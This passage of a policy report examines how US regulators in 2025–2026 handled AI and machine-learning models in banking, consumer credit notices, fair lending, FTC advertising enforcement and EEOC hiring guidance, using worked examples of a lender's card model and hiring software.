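The bank makes this classification itself and measures exposure relative to its own business. This is a problem for a model that decides, for example, which struggling customers may defer a payment, because the sums may be trivial for the bank but very important to the customers. The 2011 definition at least required the bank to consider its reputation. The new definition refers only to financial consequences, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include a rule from the same month that prohibits regulators from using reputation risk at all. Harm to the customers would have to be considered under consumer law or as an eventual cost to the bank.

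SR 26-2 helps the developers of the card model in more specific ways. Where a theoretical account of a model is impractical, validators can use interpretability measures (estimates of how much each variable influences the result) or compare the model with others. This suits an ensemble of decision trees much better than requiring a theoretical account. The timing of validation can depend on how quickly a model changes, so the bank has a better case for weekly retraining with automatic tests. If the business need is urgent, the bank can even use a model before validation is complete, provided that it understands the limits and considers controls such as a cap on use.

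SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, and it keeps the model inventory as common industry practice. It also covers vendor models. A bank that cannot see a vendor's code should still learn how the model works, test it and compare its results with actual outcomes.

### A higher bar for criticism

The agencies wrote in SR 26-2 that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone" to that statement. A footnote in the guidance explains that supervisors may still act on a breach of law, or on an unsafe or unsound practice that results from managing model risk badly. This position appears to repeat the 2021 rule.

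Four months later, however, the OCC and the FDIC changed the definition of an unsafe practice. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) sets out the new definition, in force since 2 November. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already done damage, or be likely to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The same rule sets standards for issuing MRAs. The OCC (2026) said the rule puts material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

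Examiners now have to connect missing documentation or validation, the gaps they could most easily find, to the bank's finances. For model guidance, this requirement may matter more than anything in SR 26-2 itself. An untested model behind a $6 billion card portfolio might well meet the standard at an $80 billion bank. The same model behind $100 million of personal loans probably would not, and its developers could leave much of its documentation unwritten. Findings about breaches of law are handled separately, and the OCC has proposed another rule for them.

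Supporters see this as overdue. The American Action Forum argues that examiners had stretched their discretion into areas that barely touch a bank's health. Time spent on the format of a validation report also leaves examiners less time to review loans. Opponents have a good argument too. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the higher bar because it could obstruct the oversight they need to keep up with AI. Supervisors who have to show likely material harm will often have to wait until the harm is fairly close, while process findings let them act earlier.

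I don't expect large banks to dismantle their validation departments soon, mostly for commercial reasons. Bad credit models lose money, and a bank that closed its department might have to rebuild it under the next set of regulators. Weaker enforcement is more likely to affect lower-ranked models and how much a validation team can insist on when a business unit is in a hurry.

### Generative and agentic AI

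The agencies explained in a footnote that they left out generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers the card model, since its principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

The boundary is hard to apply when an excluded model feeds a covered one. Suppose the bank uses a language model to estimate from applicants' bank statements how stable their income is, and feeds that estimate into the card model. The language model is outside SR 26-2, but the card model is covered, and validators examine the quality of its inputs. A careful validator would therefore want to test the language model, but a hurried one could cite the footnote as a reason not to.

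Opinions on the exclusion differ. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). The article agrees that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing deployment, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it and that examiners will still ask questions. It adds that the GAO had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding doesn't show that SR 11-7 was binding, because the act's definition of a rule covers much non-binding guidance. Stanley (2026) points out in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must manage these risks with or without guidance on them.

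*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that by June regulators were asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations. In July, *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted a lighter touch for low-risk uses. By October regulators' approach had shifted somewhat. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks. Banks in this position face questions without any published explanation of what a good answer is, and firms usually ask for guidance in that situation.

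#### The promised request for information

When it announced SR 26-2 in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC wrote that the three regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems.

Nearly eight months later it had apparently not appeared. Neither the OCC's list of bulletins, which runs to 2 December, nor its *2026 news releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December, includes it. Both lists include joint consultations on other subjects, such as the September proposal on managing the risks of outside suppliers, so a joint request on AI would very likely be there. The agencies' 2021 request gives some idea of what questions to expect. Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules* reports that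 it covered how banks used AI, how they governed and controlled it, what difficulties they met and whether more guidance would help.

#### What examiners received in the meantime

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners on "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses for AI following an executive order. The framework covers ordinary business uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service, and is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and expects to update it regularly.

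The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing and vendor risk. Its organising principle is that controls could be stronger where a failure would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-following agent that can initiate payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would not cover that agent, both because it is agentic and because it follows fixed rules.

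A *human in the loop* approves each output or action before it takes effect, while a *human on the loop*, a weaker form of oversight, monitors the system and can step in. The lender might need only a human on the loop for an agent that drafts letters to applicants, but a human in the loop for one that raises credit limits, at least until the bank has seen how it behaves. Model risk principles may also help, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and banks can adapt them to systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor updates continuously.

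The law firm stresses that the framework creates no expectations for banks, and the wording is consistently "may" and "could". But the OCC has given its examiners a list of topics and published that list. Judging by what Parrillo's banking interviewees described, compliance officers will read it as a sign of what the next examination will cover.

The framework is for OCC examiners, so it applies to national banks. State regulators have produced something comparable for state-chartered banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want to go further. They urge Congress to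 move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

### Britain, South Korea and India

Britain has taken nearly the opposite approach to scope. The model risk principles of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. They define a model to include methods with qualitative output, so a language model that writes a credit assessment can fall within the definition. British banks can therefore extend a general framework to new systems, but it has the same drawback that American critics saw in SR 11-7, which is that it was designed around more predictable models.

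In addition to its voluntary financial guidelines, South Korea has the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act treats loan screening as a high-impact use and imposes legal duties on the firms concerned. American lenders' credit models fall under general credit law rather than a law specific to AI.

In India the central bank has so far relied on an expert committee, which reported in August 2025. The committee recommended that every regulated firm adopt a board-approved AI policy. It also proposed that supervisors tolerate a first mistake by a firm that had sensible safeguards, so that fear of punishment would not discourage experiments. American agencies have addressed that concern less explicitly, though the committee's recommendations do not bind the central bank.

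Banks in all three countries still depend on companies that their financial supervisors do not oversee. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they mapped outside the EU legally requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. A bank in Seoul or Mumbai therefore has to rely on its contract with the vendor, as an American bank does.

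## Consumer protection guidance on credit models and AI products

Consumer protection agencies are concerned with applicants turned down by a credit model and customers who buy an AI product because of the seller's promises, while bank supervisors mainly want to know whether a credit model could lose the bank money. In the US, the CFPB and the FTC do most of this consumer protection work, and the companies they oversee usually face more risk from lawsuits than from examinations.

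### What a lender must tell the people it rejects

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons in an adverse action notice. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of the applicant's car. It need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

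The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) explains how these provisions apply to complex models. The notice requirement is the same whatever technology the lender uses, so a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau added that a creditor's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence, however complicated the model.

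It justified this strictness by the purpose of the notice. A lender that knows it will have to explain a refusal is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who learns the real reason can correct an error or pay down a debt. If a model lowers an applicant's score because of her profession but the notice lists low projected income as the reason, she might spend a year looking for a raise that would not improve her score.

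Circular 2023-03, first released in September 2023, covers the sample notice forms in Regulation B, which list lenders' most common reasons for adverse credit decisions and leave a space for others (CFPB, 2024). The bureau wrote that if no box describes the real reason, a lender may not tick the nearest one and must change the form or write the reason in. Even an accurate reason can be too broad. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably not enough, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods.

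People in the industry disagreed about whether the CFPB's 2022 circular introduced anything new. Elizabeth Sullivan of the Credit Union National Association found no new interpretation of Regulation B in it and expected minimal impact on credit unions, few of which relied only on the algorithms it covered, according to CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022). The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics called the circular a sweeping rule that the bureau had made without public comment. It also objected that lenders would be responsible for adverse action notices even when an outside firm did the underwriting and the lender had no authority over it (FedFin's *How Adverse Is This?* (2022)).

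Sullivan has the stronger argument on the main point, because the 2022 circular consists largely of quotations from the regulation and its commentary. The objection about vendors raises a practical problem, but lenders already had the duty to give reasons. Critics had a stronger case against the 2023 circular. The law firm Skadden (2024) pointed out that no reason on the sample forms is as specific as the location of a business. The commentary does support some precision, since a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Requiring the location of a business goes further, and the bureau did so without asking for comments.

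Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists both circulars among the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew in May 2025. The regulation and commentary on notices remain in effect. The April 2026 changes to Regulation B concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Lenders therefore still have to give accurate and specific reasons for decisions made by machine-learning models. The bureau's view of how much detail is enough is no longer official guidance, though someone might still argue for it in court.

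### One denial, from the score to the notice

Suppose our lender's model compares each applicant with a reference customer who scores 700, and the lender approves scores of 660 or more. For one applicant, an explanation program attributes the difference from 700 to four factors. She loses 38 points for her debts relative to her income, 27 for a spending pattern (regular payments to online gambling sites) and 12 for her short time in her job. She gains 15 for a good payment history.

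700 − 38 − 27 − 12 + 15 = 638

The applicant is 22 points short, so the lender turns her down and has to write a notice.

| Factor | Points | Wording that would probably fall short | Wording that probably works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | −38 | "Did not reach our qualifying score" | "Excessive obligations in relation to income" |
| Spending pattern | −27 | "Purchasing history" | "Payments to online gambling sites in the last six months" |
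| Short employment | −12 | "Insufficient projected income" | "Length of employment" |
| Payment history | +15 | Any mention of it as a reason | None, because it helped her |

The sample forms contain suitable wording for debts and employment but not for gambling payments, so the lender must write that reason itself. A lender that does not want to tell customers it examines their gambling has a good reason to remove the variable from the model.

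Short employment is less clearly a principal reason. The applicant would have passed with a score of 676 if only the loss for debts were removed, or 665 if only the loss for gambling payments were removed. Removing only the loss for short employment would have left her at 650, which is still a failing score. A lender could therefore argue that only debts and gambling belong in the notice. Listing all three is safer, because the commentary forbids omitting a principal reason and sets no fixed number of reasons, though it warns that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

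If the lender also used a score from a credit reporting company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that score and usually up to four key factors behind it, in order of importance. Listing those factors does not satisfy the separate credit discrimination act. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a rejected borrower's rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it.

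#### Why two explanation methods can rank the reasons differently

The 38, 27 and 12 points depend partly on the lender's choices, including its choice of reference customer. Suppose the lender replaces the customer who scores 700 with one who resembles the average applicant. The new customer has the same job history, spending and payment record but more debt, and scores 672. Our applicant's debts are only a little larger than the new customer's, so they now lower her score by 10 points instead of 38. Her other figures stay the same, and she still scores 638 (672 − 10 − 27 − 12 + 15). Her gambling payments are now the main reason, and her debts rank below her short employment, although neither she nor the model has changed.

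Another choice arises when factors interact, as they often do in machine-learning models. Suppose heavy debts alone would lower the reference score of 700 by 25 points and gambling payments alone by 14, but the two together would lower it by 65. Somebody has to decide how to divide the extra 26 points. A program that changes the reference customer into the applicant one fact at a time, starting with debts, assigns 25 points to debts and the remaining 40 to gambling. If it starts with gambling, it assigns 14 to gambling and 51 to debts. The widely used Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages over all possible orders. This gives the figures in the table, (25 + 51) / 2 = 38 for debts and (14 + 40) / 2 = 27 for gambling.

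With four factors, the notice might be the same under any of these methods because it has room to list all three harmful ones. But if a model uses sixty variables, a factor that ranks third under one method and seventh under another will appear in only one version of the notice.

The bureau acknowledged part of this problem in an endnote to the 2022 circular. It noted that explanation methods applied to a finished model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. It did not name an acceptable method or reference customer, or say how close an approximation has to be. A lender can at least check its reasons by changing the listed factors and scoring the applicant again with the actual model. It can also choose a model that simply adds up the effect of each factor. Then the only choice that affects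 the points is the reference customer, and the lender can pick one, write down why and use it for everybody. Many lenders would accept a small loss of accuracy in return.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender can give every rejected applicant an accurate reason while its model turns down Black applicants far more often than white ones. Until 2026, the effects test in Regulation B covered this situation. Even a lender with a legitimate business need for its model could be liable if a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another method with a smaller gap between groups, could reasonably have met that need just as well.

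Older scorecards gave lenders few alternatives to compare. With machine learning, developers can build many models from the same data that predict default about equally well but approve different people. The search usually begins with an estimate of the gap in approval rates between groups. Outside mortgages, the law generally forbids lenders to ask about race, so analysts infer it from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors. They then train many variants, leaving out some variables or changing the settings, and record each variant's predictive quality and approval rates. The results might look like this for a lender with $1 billion in card balances.

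| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio | Balances that go bad in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sixty variables | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | $40 million |
| Same, without three spending variables | 60% | 47% | 0.78 | $41 million |
| Retrained with a penalty for gaps between groups | 60% | 54% | 0.90 | $46 million |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the kind of choice lenders face. Under the old test, a lender that kept the original model to save $1 million would have struggled to explain why the model without the spending variables didn't meet its need equally well. The retrained model is a harder case because it costs $6 million more than the original, and Regulation B never set a cost at which an alternative stopped being good enough. A lender could not rely on the four-fifths rule either, since it is a rule of thumb for hiring and even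 the second model falls just below it.

The two alternatives also differ legally. When analysts build the model without spending variables, they use estimated race only to compare finished models. When they retrain the model, they use it during training to steer the program toward a particular result. That brings the lender closer to treating applicants differently because of race, which the credit statute prohibits.

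### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits against it

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the CFPB's April 2026 rule removes every reference to the effects test or disparate impact from Regulation B. Under the new text, a neutral criterion can be unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

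The bureau argued mainly from the statute's text, concluding that the best reading covers only intentional discrimination and that the bureau therefore did not need to weigh the statute's purpose. It also argued on policy grounds that fear of liability might deter lenders from policies that would widen access to credit, and might push them to balance their results by race, which could violate the Constitution.

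On 27 May, two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies that test credit models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in the federal court in Washington. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that Congress modelled the credit statute on the Supreme Court's approach to employment discrimination, which covers unintended effects. They note that a 1976 Senate report cites the leading employment case, and that bills to limit the statute to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. They also object that the bureau gave no example of a lender that had been deterred by disparate impact or had resorted to racial balancing.

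The objection about missing examples is strong because agencies normally have to support their predictions with some evidence. The plaintiffs' argument about the statute's meaning is weaker than fifty years of official practice might suggest. The Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that the credit statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau. The employment statute, by contrast, expressly refers to practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status.

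The bureau's concern about racial balancing carries some weight against the retrained model in the table, but much less against dropping three variables. The plaintiffs reply that credit is not zero-sum and that removing an unnecessary barrier helps all borrowers. That holds in the table, where white approvals do not fall, but it would not hold for a lender with a fixed lending budget, which would have to turn away some people the original model would have accepted.

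The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on 21 July. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer reports that the October lawsuit, brought by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations, is before the federal court in Massachusetts. Two courts could therefore disagree about the same rule.

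The bureau itself observed that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). A mortgage lender therefore has nearly as much reason to look for alternatives as before, while the maker of a credit card model may have to worry about disparate impact only in certain states. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights protections in lending and other fields and promised to keep enforcing them, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). In November, according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve cautioned that lenders may end up discriminating by proxy if they base credit decisions on applicants' rental and job histories.

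If a lender tests its model, finds a large gap and keeps the model anyway, a plaintiff might use the test record as evidence of intent. Under the effects test, a lender could not protect itself by not testing, because the gap itself could make it liable. Under the new text, a lender may benefit from not testing, because it creates no such record.

#### What the testing firms say happened to their business

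BLDS analyses credit policies and models for lenders, and SolasAI licenses software that looks for the sources of a gap and suggests alternatives. Both allege that clients have cut spending on their services in response to the rule. SolasAI also alleges that some prospective clients paused contract talks in anticipation of the rule, and that the company had to delay raising capital. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which runs a platform where companies can test ways to make models fairer, says the rule removes companies' main incentive to use it.

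These are allegations in a complaint. Plaintiffs have to show that a rule harmed them before a court will hear the case, so the two companies had a strong incentive to describe their losses, and they gave no figures and named no clients. They filed eight weeks before the rule took effect, when lenders were still formally subject to the effects test in Regulation B. If their account is accurate, some clients apparently stopped buying as soon as they could see that this liability was going away.

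The obvious interpretation is that lenders paid for testing to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that years of official encouragement alone would not have kept the orders coming. The complaint also supports a second explanation. The bureau had suggested that efforts to reduce disparate impact encourage unlawful discrimination, so lenders may have cut back because testing had begun to look legally risky. The Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce raised a similar concern in their comments on the proposal. Either way, lenders were responding to a change in what they could be sued for.

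Industry opinion was less uniform than the bureau's reasoning implied. The Innovation Council, whose members include Block, Chime and Upstart, told the bureau that disparate impact offered a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". Companies like these say their newer data and models reach borrowers whom traditional scores miss, so a legal test that compares models on that basis can favour them.

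### The FTC and AI products

The FTC can also enforce the credit statute against lenders outside banking, and it was examining behavioural credit models long before the CFPB wrote its circulars. In 2008 it sued CompuCredit, a card company, alleging that it had cut customers' credit limits based partly on visits to places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The FTC described this use of spending data again in a 2016 report on big data. In 2023 the CFPB cited the case and the report in guidance to support its point about purchasing history, although neither agency had issued a binding rule on the practice.

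Most of the FTC's AI guidance concerns what companies say about their products. The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices is general, and the commission has explained it in policy statements that do not mention AI. Under its 1983 statement on deception, a claim is unlawful if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Under its policy on advertising, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises a fraud detector as 99 percent accurate therefore needs supporting test results before the advertisement appears.

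The agency's staff gave practical advice on applying these principles in posts on its business blog. In *Keep your AI claims in check* (2023), staff asked companies whether they were exaggerating what a product could do, had evidence that it worked better than a product without AI, and understood its risks, and whether the product actually used AI. An earlier post, from 2021, advised companies to test algorithms for discriminatory results before using them and periodically afterwards. Such posts resemble technical assistance and are useful mainly to marketing departments that want to know what lawyers will object to.

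#### Warning letters

In a warning letter to a named company, FTC staff describe a practice that may be illegal and usually ask the company to stop and to report the steps it has taken. The letter does not prove a violation, and the agency would still have to build a case.

One variety, the *notice of penalty offenses*, has more legal effect. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of winning refunds in federal court. But the act allows civil penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, against a company that knew the commission had already found a practice unlawful in a case against someone else. The FTC sends the notice to establish that knowledge. In October 2021 the FTC sent notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies.

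This is one of the few ways an agency letter directly increases what a company can lose. Its use for AI products is seriously limited because the earlier finding must come from a contested case before the commission, not a settlement, and the FTC has settled most of its AI cases. It can warn an AI company about a long-standing deceptive practice, such as invented testimonials, but it has few litigated decisions about problems specific to AI.

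#### Enforcement as a form of guidance

The FTC's blog posts are not legally binding, so the agency relies on cases to make them credible. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. Each published complaint shows other companies what the agency objects to in more detail than a blog post does. Compliance staff can assume that the agency would bring a similar case again.

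That assumption failed in another of the five cases, against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The commission treated this as supplying the means for deception, and Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering the feature. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who objected to punishing a company because customers might misuse its tool. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That December, in response to a call in the White House's July 2025 AI plan for a review of earlier FTC cases, the commission set the Rytr order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation.

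The FTC continued to police AI claims in 2025. It finalised the DoNotPay order and brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53 percent accurate on ordinary text. In September it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions, especially to children. Companies can infer that exaggerating what a product does is still risky, but that building a tool others could abuse is less risky than it was in 2024.

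The FTC has been less clear about its older advice. Wired reported in March 2025 that the agency had removed more than 300 posts from its business blog, including guidance on AI, and in October that more AI posts had disappeared, among them one on the risk of consumer harm. The CFPB, by contrast, published a list of the guidance it was withdrawing. A company reading the FTC's site could not easily tell whether the agency had changed its mind about particular advice or had removed everything from the previous administration.

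In December 2025 an executive order gave the FTC 90 days to write a policy statement on how the FTC Act applies to AI, including when the act overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. This is an unusual use of a policy statement, which normally explains how the agency intends to enforce its own statute. A policy statement cannot override a state law, so a company sued by a state would still have to persuade a judge that the FTC Act overrides the law in question.

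## Technical assistance on AI in hiring

Suppose our lender buys software to help hire staff for a new call centre. The software scores recorded answers to interview questions, and only applicants above a cut-off meet a manager. Unlike a rejected borrower, a rejected job applicant usually has no right to the reasons, so someone who suspects discrimination has little evidence except how the software treated whole groups. The EEOC's advice on race and sex in hiring software therefore dealt mostly with comparing groups, using a method from guidelines that date from 1978.

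### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and neither was closely related to job performance. Congress wrote this principle, known as disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

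The statute doesn't give a figure for how large the gap must be, but the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* do. The EEOC, the Labor and Justice departments and the Civil Service Commission issued them in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact.

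If the interview software passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and the four-fifths rule flags the tool. With 48 women the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the tool passes. If the lender advertises nationally and the software passes 600 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, the ratio is still 0.80, but chance is now a very poor explanation for the gap. A standard check divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. Overall, 1,080 of 2,000 applicants passed, a rate of 0.54, so

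z = (0.60 − 0.48) / √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.12 / 0.0223 ≈ 5.4

Courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious.

| Men passed | Women passed | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | Flagged | 2.1 |
| 60 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 0.80 | Passes | 1.7 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.80 | Passes | 5.4 |
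| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Flagged | 0.9 |
| 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Passes | 7.5 |

With ten applicants of each sex, the rule flags a gap that could easily be due to chance, and one more successful woman would remove the flag. In the last row, the software rejects women five times as often as men, but the ratio looks acceptable because nearly everyone passes. The Guidelines partly address these problems by letting agencies disregard a large gap based on very few people and act on a smaller one that is statistically and practically significant. Hiring software often screens thousands of applicants, so the rows with large numbers matter most for AI.

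An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must validate it by producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. The employer can show that scores correlate with later job performance, that the test samples the work itself (a typing test for a typist), or that the test measures a trait the job depends on. A vendor of interview software would probably try the first kind by comparing existing staff's scores with their performance ratings.

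### What the EEOC told employers and vendors

EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), the commission's first document on the subject, concerned disability. The Justice Department issued its own document the same day, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The commission warned that an employer might fail to offer a reasonable accommodation, such as a different test format, to someone who needs one. It also warned that a tool might screen out a person who could do the job with an accommodation, or might ask questions that amount to a medical inquiry, which the law forbids before a job offer.

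The four-fifths rule is almost useless for detecting disability discrimination. Software that scores speech patterns may give a low score to an applicant who stammers, but a pool of a hundred applicants might include only one person who stammers, and disabilities differ too much to be treated as a single group. The commission therefore recommended that employers tell applicants what a tool measures and how to ask for an alternative.

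EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applied Title VII's disparate-impact rules to résumé scanners, chatbots that reject candidates, video interview software and games that produce "job fit" scores. Such a tool counts as a selection procedure under the 1978 Guidelines if an employer uses it to make or inform a decision. Its example was a personality test scored by an algorithm, which 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants passed. The pass rates are 60 and 30 percent, a ratio of 0.50, which is well below the four-fifths threshold.

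The commission also warned that it might not accept a ratio above four-fifths as proof that a procedure was lawful, because smaller gaps can matter when an employer makes many selections, and courts often prefer a test of statistical significance. It suggested that employers ask vendors which of the two standards they had used. If a vendor told the lender that its software "meets the four-fifths rule", the lender would still need to ask further questions.

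An employer that buys a tool may be responsible for the discrimination it causes, even if the vendor said the tool was fair. This advice probably mattered most, since the vendor knows how the software works but the employer is the obvious one to sue. The vendor may also have tested the software on people very different from the employer's applicants, and it normally sees only its own stage of the hiring process. Suppose an employer uses one company's résumé scanner and another's interview software, and each passes women at 85 percent of the rate for men. Both vendors can report that their tools meet the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, and only the employer has the figures to calculate it.

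The commission's last question was whether an employer that finds an adverse impact may change the tool. It said that employers generally may. It also warned developers that their work, as with credit models, often produces several comparable versions of a tool, and that an employer may be liable if it passes over a less discriminatory one. The chair, Charlotte Burrows, said the document would help "employers and tech developers as they design and adopt new technologies", according to The Employer Handbook's *A new resource from the EEOC could help employers avoid bias claims*.

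The 2023 document covered only one part of the legal test, whether a tool has a disparate impact. It did not explain how to validate a machine-learning model against job performance. The 1978 Guidelines assume that an employer can describe what a test measures, which is hard to do for a model that found its own patterns in recordings. Employers needed help with validation at least as much as with calculating disparate impact. The EEOC removed both documents from its website in January 2025.

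### Why the commission used technical assistance

Under Title VII, the EEOC can make rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) confirms. It can therefore tell employers which records to keep, but it cannot require them to test their software for gaps between groups.

The commission can also sue private employers, but lawsuits clarify the law slowly. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled with the EEOC for $365,000 over software that had automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A programmed age limit is clearly intentional discrimination, so employers learned nothing from the case about how the law applies to software that learns a pattern no one programmed.

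The 1978 Guidelines are also an encouraging precedent. They don't bind private employers, but the Supreme Court had already said in *Griggs* that the EEOC's interpretations deserved "great deference", and employers and judges used the Guidelines for more than forty years. Courts now defer to such documents only to the extent that they find the reasoning persuasive.

Politics is a likely reason the EEOC chose technical assistance. Lack of power does not fully explain the choice, because the agency can make binding rules on disability discrimination, and in 2022 it issued technical assistance on that subject too. Technical assistance needs no vote of the commissioners, so both AI documents went out with only the chair's approval. Burrows, the Democratic chair, did not have a majority either time, because Republicans held three of the five seats in May 2022 and the commission was split two to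 two a year later. A binding rule or formal guidance would have needed at least one Republican vote.

The commission held a public meeting on AI in January 2023 and accepted written comments for 15 days afterwards, including some from vendors, industry groups and civil rights groups. The commenters addressed the subject in general because the commission did not publish a draft.

### How hiring-software firms used the rule

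By the time the EEOC wrote about AI, some vendors had already adopted the four-fifths rule. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) examined the public disclosures of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Most of the companies mentioned bias, but only a few referred to the four-fifths rule. Those that described their methods tended to measure a model's selection rates by group, remove the inputs that contributed most to a gap, and retrain the model.

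The vendors had a legal reason to work this way. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. The lender's vendor cannot give every woman five extra points, but it can drop a variable, such as speaking speed, that lowers women's scores and adds little to the prediction, because the resulting model scores every applicant by the same rules.

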